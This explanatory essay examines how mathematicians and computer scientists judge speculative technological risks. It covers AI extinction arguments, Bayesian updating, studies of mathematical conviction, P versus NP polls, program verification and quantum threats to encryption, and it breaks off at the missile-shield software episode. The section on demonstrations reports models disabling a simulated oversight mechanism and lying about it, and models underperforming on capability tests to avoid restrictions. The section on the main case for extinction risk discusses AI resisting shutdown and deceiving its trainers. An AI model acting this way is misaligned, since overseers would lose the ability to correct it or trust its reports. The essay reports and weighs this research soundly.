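# How mathematicians and computer scientists judge warnings about untested technological dangers, and what persuades them

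## What is a speculative risk claim, and what could count as evidence for one?

A speculative risk claim is a claim that a technology could cause serious harm, made before the harm has happened and hard to test directly. Physicists faced one when people asked whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might set off a global catastrophe. The best-documented case is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. It is older than modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts, notes that in the early days of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about losing control of machines.

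Mathematicians and computer scientists matter to these debates partly because they build or understand the technology, and partly because their fields have demanding standards for arguments. They disagree about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Extinction risk from AI is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential catastrophe" is a wider term that generally also includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

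### Why the usual tests are missing

Most estimates of danger start from a count of past events. A car insurer looks up the accidents of similar drivers and adjusts for age and type of car. Statisticians call the set of similar past cases a reference class, and the frequency of the event within it the base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that AI extinction has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these bears on whether anyone will build, or lose control of, superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks).

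Good theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts nobody has seen. Nobody has a comparable model for the unknowns in AI, which concern technological progress and governance.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this point against sceptics. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

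The other usual test is experiment, but as Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) observe in *Extinction Risks from AI*, nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect experiments typically require someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real.

This leaves governments in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that a high evidentiary bar leads to systematic neglect of unprecedented harms. That seems right, but governments still need a way to decide which unprecedented harms deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments do not spend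 much effort on alien invasion, which would also be unprecedented.

### Four kinds of reason

Someone who wants to persuade a technical audience of a speculative risk claim can offer a formal argument, statistical evidence, a demonstration or testimony.

A formal argument has stated premises and definitions, and a reader can check its steps one by one. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of Alice, who aims a rocket at the Moon. Bob objects that the Moon will move and that the rocket is too slow to arrive before it does. Bob may be wrong, but Alice now knows exactly what to measure. The conclusion of a formal argument can be no firmer than its premises, and it is often weaker than it sounds. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, a short online essay, argues from the premises that AI will probably change every aspect of life extremely fast and that rapid change is hard to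 steer when powerful parties want different things. It follows only that the change could go very badly for humans, and the essay deliberately puts no probability on that. Readers of such arguments tend to ask how, concretely, the disaster would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), the latter a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote out scenarios to answer that question in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. A scenario makes a possibility vivid and checkable, but it doesn't give a probability either. Any argument may also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. When an argument concludes that a disaster is very unlikely, the chance of such a mistake can be much larger than the probability it gives for the disaster, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed in *Probing the Improbable*, using the Large Hadron Collider as their test case.

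Statistical evidence consists of counts, such as the number of flights and the number of failures. Most scientists prefer this kind of evidence, but a short clean record can badly mislead them. Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected the warnings. The successes were weak evidence of safety, because a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of loss on every flight would still survive nine flights in a row about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A clean record is even weaker evidence about harms that would happen only once, or only with systems more capable than any that exist.

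A demonstration lets the audience see a result rather than an argument that it could occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several from AI laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but it is much less clear how often it would occur outside the laboratory, and with what consequences. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a study in which AI models recommended tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The 95% figure is reliable, but nobody knows how far human leaders would defer to the advice.

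Testimony is the word of people who know more about a subject. The best-known example in this debate is the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that placed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in AI, all signed it. How much weight such a statement deserves depends on whether the signatories would have said the same if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the field then reinforces the belief. Joe Carlsmith, whose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is among the most careful statements of the worry, concedes that the people he discusses it with most are "heavily selected for being concerned". Casper and colleagues see a bias towards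 reassurance, since technology companies fund or employ much of the field and stand to lose from regulation. Both biases are plausible, and it is not clear that they cancel out.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

Changing the probability one gives a claim, in response to evidence or argument, is called updating, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The probability a person starts with, before considering the new evidence, is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a multiplication:

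new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a claim a prior probability of 1% and then finds evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Take 1,000 such claims, and suppose 10 are true. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, it turns up for 5 true claims and 99 false ones. The probability that a claim with this evidence is true is therefore 5 in 104, or about 4.8%. That is nearly five times the prior, but the claim is still very probably false.

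Three people with different priors could see the same evidence and agree that it is five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Prior | After one such piece of evidence | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 97% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 56% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Nobody in the table has made an error. The last column assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that they are linked only by whether the claim is true. The opinions of three experts who took their view from the same book would not be independent in this sense.

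Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction from AI mostly reflect people's priors, because so little evidence exists that could shift them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast had said about AI, and compared optimists with pessimists. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments over existential risk but only 19% of the root disagreements. Beliefs about what causes what accounted for 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts for another 26%. This pattern fits a dispute in which both sides mostly accept the same observations, though podcast guests are not a random sample and what people say on air may not be why they believe it.

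People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If a researcher expects dangerous and harmless models to misbehave equally often in a contrived test, the misbehaviour has a ratio of one for them and should not change their estimate of the risk.

Lohn raises a more basic objection, that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Imagine a die with three visible faces, one bearing a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. The visible faces suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn wants experts to report separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much they don't know. A policymaker would want to know whether a stated probability of 25% stands for 0.25 in favour, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A Bayesian can reply that a decision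 still requires one number, and that ignorance is reflected in how easily new evidence changes that number.

### The main case for extinction risk from AI

Proponents argue roughly as follows. Companies want AI systems that can complete long tasks in spite of obstacles, and a system that does this reliably is, in effect, pursuing a goal. Engineers train a neural network until its behaviour scores well rather than writing the goal in by hand, so the network may come to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores in training, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar. Resources, influence and staying switched on will usually help the system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares this to drivers with different destinations who all stop for fuel. Philosophers call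 this pattern instrumental convergence, and it requires no malice. A system with such a goal and abilities far beyond any human's would have reason to stop people from altering it or shutting it down, and the skill to succeed, so its developers would not get a second attempt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, concludes in *The Problem* that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues more conditionally that, without substantial effort to prevent it, such systems could learn to deceive their trainers and might irreversibly undermine human control. AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued the arguments, calls the case "suggestive but not watertight".

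Critics of the step about unintended goals mostly accept that training is imperfect but deny that the goals would be wrong enough to matter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes that a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned. He finds the familiar examples of training gone wrong, such as an agent that put a bucket over its head so that it would see no unwatered tomatoes, too simple to support a forecast of catastrophe. He also told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This would not persuade MIRI, which holds that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. The two sides assign different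 likelihood ratios to the same observation.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts an earlier step in the argument, from useful behaviour to relentless pursuit of a goal. A system can run a company's marketing competently without seizing every opportunity in the universe to improve it. Companies have since deployed many more AI agents, which weakens the hope that the market will prefer passive tools but does not show that agents become relentless.

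Thorstad mainly disputes the step about power. He argues that even if power would be useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that a system with those goals will seek it, much less to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve most of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the case therefore need the stronger claim that the systems would care too little about anything else to hold back, and to support it they have to return to the argument about how wrong the systems' goals would be.

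A more basic objection than those about training or power is that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. On this view, a mind general enough to be superintelligent could also reflect on its goals and reject monstrous ones. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that this hope depends on strong assumptions about objective morality. Nobody can rule those assumptions out, so the chance that they are true lowers the risk without eliminating it.

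The usual reply to the claim that people could not correct a far more capable system is that they will never face one suddenly. Ten of the optimistic arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected rest on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence, an objection that has to be re-examined with each new generation of models. LeCun's version depends less on dates. He argues that progress will be gradual, discoveries will spread quickly through the industry, and people will have AI assistants that block hostile systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Grace adds that human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to outdo that effort alone. Yampolskiy answers the gradualists that countermeasures have always come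 after failures from which people could recover, and that people could not recover from extinction.

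## How do mathematicians and computer scientists become convinced in their own work?

A mathematical claim becomes a theorem only when someone proves it. Until then mathematicians call it a conjecture, however many examples support it. This rule covers what mathematicians will certify, but they can privately believe a claim without proof, so the rule doesn't show that they would dismiss a warning about an untested technology. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) draws on interviews, surveys and experiments. It concludes that some mathematicians become highly confident through examples or through trust in other people, and that some keep doubts about proofs they have read.

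### Famous authors

The clearest evidence on trust comes from *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009), which reports three online experiments with research mathematicians. Participants read short arguments and rated how persuaded they were on a slider from 0 (not persuaded) to 100 (totally persuaded). Whether they saw the author's name was random.

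One argument, by the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers, supported the conjecture that a million sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. Gowers argued that the digits of π seem to behave like random digits, and that a random sequence would eventually contain such a run. Another argument was a picture that the number theorist J. E. Littlewood offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The last was a conventional formal proof, taken from a textbook in the first and third experiments and from the mathematician George Pólya in the second. The table gives the average rating without the author's name, then with it.

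| Participants | Informal argument about π | Picture | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 researchers | 36, then 46 | 36, then 53 | 82, then 80 |
| 71 researchers | 28, then 40 | 40, then 64 | 79, then 79 |
| 214 researchers | 24, then 36 | 36, then 48 | 90, then 84 |

A famous name raised the ratings of the informal argument and the picture by 10 to 24 points. It had no detectable effect on the ratings of the formal proofs, where the small differences could be due to chance. In the third experiment, participants were told to use only the information in the argument, but the name still added more than 11 points.

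Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest this pattern arises because a name can reduce only the doubt that remains after reading. One participant gave a sensible reason for being swayed, saying that a reputable mathematician would mention any contrary evidence he knew of. In the terms of the previous section, Gowers's endorsement has a likelihood ratio above one. The formal proofs in the experiments were short enough to check, so readers had little doubt left for a name to reduce. These results don't show whether a name would make a proof more convincing if it were too long for most readers to follow.

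Individual ratings varied widely. Without Gowers's name, one researcher gave the π argument 0 and another gave it 100. The first experiment also included 194 undergraduates, who found the π argument more persuasive than the researchers did. Littlewood's name did not raise the undergraduates' ratings of his picture. Experience may make people more willing to take a picture seriously. Of the 36 students who commented on the picture, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof. Only 2 of the 35 researchers who commented made that objection, and 12 discussed how easily one could turn the picture into a proof.

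Surveys suggest that trust matters for proofs too, at least when people don't have time to check them. Weber and Mejia-Ramos surveyed 118 mathematicians, and Weber and colleagues report that 72% agreed it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it. 83% agreed that an author they trusted could make them very confident in a published proof. Referees, whose job is to check, were more divided. Of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% said a trusted author could make them very confident in a manuscript and 41% disagreed. Some mathematicians refuse to rely on others at all. One told interviewers that she would be "psychologically disabled" from using a result whose proof she couldn't follow, even if someone she respected immensely believed it.

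Mathematicians and computer scientists also use reputation to decide what to read. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a claimed breakthrough from Alexander Razborov, a leading figure in the field, gets more of his attention than the same claim from an unknown "Roofus McDoofus". This saves time, but an unknown author with a good argument may never be read.

### Examples and patterns

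Mathematicians know that examples can mislead. For instance, 1141*n*² + 1 is not a perfect square for any whole number *n* from 1 up to about 10²⁵, but it is for some larger *n*. Even so, 26 of 97 mathematicians told Weber that they had at some time in their professional work become convinced of a claim because it held in many cases.

Weber mainly wanted to know which examples would persuade the 97 participants. He told them that no term of a certain sequence was a perfect square. About half of them saw that the square roots of the first twelve terms were not whole numbers, and learned that a computer had found no square among the first 10,000 terms. The others saw that the terms alternately left remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 4, and learned that a computer had confirmed this for 10,000 terms. A perfect square always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so no term that fits this pattern can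 be a square. The average rating was 16 out of 100 in the first group and 44 in the second.

The difference makes sense. Most numbers are not squares, so a sequence with nothing special about it would probably pass the first test too, but ten thousand remainders would almost never alternate perfectly by chance. Mathematicians were in effect asking how likely the evidence would be if there were no underlying reason for the claim to be true. They still disagreed, with ratings in the second group ranging from 0 to 100.

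The same reasoning explains why many mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ by 2014, but the pattern in the results is more persuasive than the number of cases checked. The number 10 is a sum of two primes in two ways (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), and larger numbers tend to have more. Every even number tested above 100,000 had over 500, while a counterexample would have none. The philosopher Alan Baker finds such evidence convincing for Goldbach but not for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. Hilary Putnam was not convinced about Goldbach.

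### P versus NP

Theoretical computer science has its own famous case of belief without proof, which concerns whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the two classes are the same, every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method of finding them.

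The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his colleagues three times on whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2019), in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, reports that 61 of 100 respondents thought the classes were different in 2002, 126 of 152 in 2012, and 109 of 124 in 2019. In 2019, the figure was 99% among people he knew to have thought seriously about the problem. He could name little or no progress on it between the 2012 and 2019 polls. Much of the rise from 2002 to 2012 matches a fall in the number who said they didn't know, from 22 to 2. The samples were not random; Gasarch (2002) found his first hundred respondents by posting to newsgroups and emailing theorists whose addresses he happened to have.

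Respondents gave verdicts more often than reasons. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, compared people who think P equals NP to people who think Elvis is alive, which shows his confidence without explaining it. One reason that does appear is that a long search has failed. Tom Wong doubts that a fast method exists for a related problem, factoring large numbers, because so much effort has gone into finding one. The argument also applies to P versus NP, since a fast method for any one of the hardest problems in NP would give a fast method for all of them, and people have wanted such methods for decades.

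Donald Knuth, who leans towards P = NP, pointed out that the question is only whether a fast algorithm exists, and that mathematicians have already proved that fast algorithms exist for some problems without being able to say what they are. If that could happen here, decades of failed searching are weaker evidence that no fast algorithm exists. Dmytro Taranovsky sided with the majority but still saw substantial uncertainty because "we fundamentally do not understand computation".

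Other people's opinions also mattered to some respondents. Gasarch asked those who believed the classes were different to imagine that three eminent theorists knocked at 3 a.m., said that someone had settled the question, and left without giving the answer. Of 89 people, 72 would still expect the classes to be different. Gasarch himself would switch to expecting equality, because a single clever algorithm could suddenly prove it, whereas he thinks a proof of difference is a long way off. Several respondents pointed out that all three visitors were known to believe in a difference. András Salamon would have changed his answer if the visitors had been known to believe in equality.

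Claimed proofs have had much less influence than these opinions. In *our thoughts on pnp*, Ken Regan (2020) counted 116 attempts on a list last updated by its keeper in 2016. Of these, 62 claimed that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP, although informed opinion heavily favored P ≠ NP. Regan suggests that people find it easier to imagine they have found one algorithm that works than to imagine they have ruled out infinitely many.

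On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result through two formulas for square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in the signs of their terms. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but Anthropic's proof establishes that any method of calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of the table's size. The result does not settle P versus NP, which was still open in late November. However, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

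Some other strong beliefs were tested in the same month. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, as most mathematicians had expected. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the power of *n* that describes how the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables grows. Many theorists felt sure it was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" in 2 over decades. He had been sceptical, though he says he had no strong argument for a higher value. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that experts can agree firmly for decades and still be wrong, even in a field with very strict standards.

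Experts were worse at predicting timing. In 2002, 17 of Gasarch's 100 respondents expected someone to resolve P versus NP before 2020. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, admits that he also misjudged the timing for the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem of the field. In January 2026 he thought a proof was 10 to 20 years away, but one appeared about seven months later.

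### When a proof leaves doubt

A proof should end uncertainty about a claim, and in simple cases it usually does, but mathematicians do not always agree about what counts as a proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians a short purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Two smaller studies used a pair of elementary arguments that other mathematicians had picked as clear examples, one valid and one invalid. Of 20 mathematicians, only 14 accepted the valid argument and only 12 rejected the invalid one.

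Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on proofs that used standard methods, which suggests that validity is not a matter of taste. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they regarded both as unusual.

Length causes a different problem. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%. The mathematician Michael Aschbacher wrote in 2005 that the proof classifying the finite simple groups, then some 10,000 pages long, certainly contained undetected errors. He still regarded the theorem as proved, presumably because he expected the errors to be repairable. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024)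 describes publication as often only the first step towards acceptance, which comes when a result has held up over time and other mathematicians have used it.

### Can anyone prove that a program works?

Computer scientists argued over this feature of proof. Verifying a program means proving that it meets its specification on every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that verification would not give programmers the confidence that proof gives mathematicians. They argued that people come to believe a theorem because mathematicians read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, finding mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a large program, which could run to thousands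 of lines and would be dull and useful for nothing else.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming methods, called an earlier version of De Millo and colleagues' paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. He wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, so that the proof would stay short enough to understand. Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that an election cannot decide which. Both sides had a point, since Lamport was describing what makes a proof correct and De Millo and colleagues were describing how people come to know that it is.

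The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a program will do on a real computer. He thought the social side of proof was beside the point. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, or about a program running on an imaginary machine whose rules hold by definition. But a program running on a real computer is a physical process, and only observation can show whether the chip follows the rules.

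Ten computer scientists, several of them prominent in verification, sent the journal an angry joint letter, and a long exchange followed. Defenders of verification answered that they had never promised certainty about hardware. They saw a proof as conditional on a model of the machine and as a supplement to testing. But Tony Hoare, a founder of the method, had made the kind of claim Fetzer was attacking. He wrote in 1969 that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. The more modest position survived the dispute, and it is hard to fault, because a proof removes one source of error and makes the remaining assumptions easier to find.

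Computers have since weakened the argument about unread proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean version of the apparent proof is 17.4 million lines long. No community of readers will ever discuss those lines, but the computer's check does not depend on such discussion.

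A gap like the one Fetzer described remains, in a slightly different place. Gasarch points out that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the computer will verify a different theorem from the one intended. Mathematicians can usually check the translation by reading the definitions. The gap is much wider when a formal argument concerns how a company, a government or an untested machine will behave.

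Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. Of the 118 in the survey by Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 74% said they sometimes read published proofs to understand the mathematics, without checking for errors. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow was correct, but complained that it had taught them very little.

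### Habits that mathematicians might bring to a warning

People often say that mathematical training teaches a habit of looking for counterexamples, and some direct evidence supports this. When Weber asked eight mathematicians to judge purported proofs, they often tested doubtful steps on particular numbers. His experiment with the sequence suggests that mathematicians also care whether a test could easily have failed. Someone with this habit who hears that powerful systems always seek more power might look for a system that doesn't.

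Experiments have also documented distrust of informal arguments within mathematics. Without a famous name attached, the π argument and the picture averaged between 24 and 40 out of 100, while the formal proofs averaged between 79 and 90. Those informal arguments were very short, so the ratings cannot show that mathematicians object to long chains of reasoning in particular. The case for that rests on arithmetic. Ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to hold will all hold only about 35% of the time. People who work with long proofs plausibly feel this more keenly than others, but the experiments did not test it. The arithmetic can also mislead, because the steps of a real argument are often related and there may be more than one route to the conclusion.

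Mathematicians ask for definitions as part of their daily work, since nobody can prove a statement about an undefined term. None of these studies measured whether mathematicians ask for definitions more often than other people when discussing a new technology, or whether missing definitions make them less willing to believe a claim.

That limit applies to all three habits, because every experiment here used mathematical arguments. A mathematician may well be rigorous about primes but rely on instinct about politics. If the results on authority carry over, reputation should matter a good deal in debates about speculative risks, where even a careful reader still has plenty of doubt after reading the argument.

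## When have technical experts accepted a warning before anything went wrong?

Evidence about how technical experts treat real warnings has to come mainly from history, where three cases are well documented. Cryptographers came to accept that a large quantum computer, which nobody had built, would one day break the encryption in common use. Computer scientists disagreed about whether anyone could trust the software for a missile shield. Physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and soon decided that it could not.

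### Quantum computers and encryption

A website that uses RSA encryption publishes a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. In the early 1990s most specialists thought no ordinary computer could recover the primes from a large enough product.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at AT&T, found a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, a machine that stores information in delicate quantum states called qubits. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* shows that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. It also gives a fast method for discrete logarithms, the kind of problem behind most of the public-key systems in use that don't rely on factoring.

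Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it takes a smaller number, such as 7, and finds the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49, which lies between 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the factors are 3 and 5. For a number with 600 digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer could hold the whole pattern in one quantum state and use interference to find its length, much as scattered X-rays reveal the spacing of atoms in a crystal.

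A specialist could check Shor's argument on paper. The doubt was whether a quantum computer could be built, and Shor himself called the machine hypothetical. Outside disturbances easily corrupt a qubit, and factoring a large number takes billions of operations. Ordinary computers guard against errors by keeping copies, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring it to look for damage destroys it. In a 1996 magazine article, the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond asked whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare.

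Shor had already begun to answer the objection in 1995, when he described a way to spread the information in one qubit over nine. A machine could then locate an error by comparing the nine, without measuring the information itself. Within a few years several groups proved that if each operation goes wrong rarely enough, a machine can correct errors faster than they accumulate and run for as long as the computation requires, though it needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. After that, doubters had to argue that engineers would never get the error rate low enough in a large machine, a claim laboratories could test year by year.

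*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, a 2015 article from the professional information security association ISACA, reported that people had stopped asking if quantum computers would become a reality and started asking when. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* made the same point, citing the lack of any known fundamental barrier to building them.

A machine that is many years away can still require action now. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must change their encryption before large machines exist, and sooner still if their secrets have to last. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put this as an inequality, which Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* explains. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years that migration to new encryption will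 take, and Z the number of years until someone has a capable machine. There is trouble if

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration will take 8, and a capable quantum computer is 15 years away. Records that the hospital sends in year 8, just before it finishes migrating, must stay secret until year 18, but a quantum computer could read them from year 15 if somebody has kept a copy. The same is true of everything it sends between year 5 and year 8, so to be safe it would have to finish migrating in 5 years. Attackers can already store encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

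People sometimes call this a theorem, but it is one line of arithmetic. It is useful because an organisation can estimate X and Y for itself, leaving only Z to argue about.

To estimate Z, the time until a machine can break current encryption, Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani regularly survey specialists. Their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, gives the answers of 26 experts, who on average put the chance of such a machine at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. The averages are ranges because the experts chose bands of probability, which can be read pessimistically or optimistically. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023) gave about 31% within a decade, up from 27% the year before. The experts in the 2025 survey disagreed widely. According to Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*,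 half of them put the 10-year chance at roughly 50% or higher, including six who put it above 70%, while the other half put it lower.

The hospital doesn't have to settle that disagreement. Its total is 18 years, and the survey implies a better than even chance that the machine will arrive within 15, so the hospital's chance of trouble is also better than even. An organisation whose total is only 10 years would still face at least a 28% chance.

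One reason to discount the survey is that its respondents, who are leaders in quantum research and commercialisation, may well be optimistic about their own field. Another is that Mosca and Piani's company, evolutionQ, sells quantum-safe products, according to a disclosure in the full 2024 report. In April 2015 Mosca gave one chance in seven that a quantum computer would break some basic public-key system by 2026, and one in two by 2031. Such a machine is still a future prospect in the survey, but Mosca thought that was the most likely outcome, so its absence tells us very little about his judgement.

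Specialists can also follow a more concrete measure, the number of physical qubits an attack would need. HSBC reports in *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* that when it began preparing four years earlier, a widely cited estimate for breaking RSA was 20 million qubits. In 2025, Google researcher Craig Gidney published an estimate below one million. But Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the usual benchmark, RSA with a 2,048-bit key, is the wrong one to watch, because recent work makes a common form of elliptic-curve encryption vulnerable much earlier.

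Governments began preparing to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited candidates for replacement encryption in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024, 30 years after Shor's algorithm. Its draft timetable, from the same year, would discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow RSA and elliptic-curve systems after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. HSBC's 2026 account describes the targets as moving and regulators' expectations as accelerating, so organisations would be unwise to rely on having until 2035.

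### The software for a missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon became known as Star Wars. Sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would destroy Soviet missiles in flight, with computers directing the battle. In 1985 its managers asked the software engineer David Parnas to join a nine-member panel on the computing. He resigned on 28 June, within weeks of joining.

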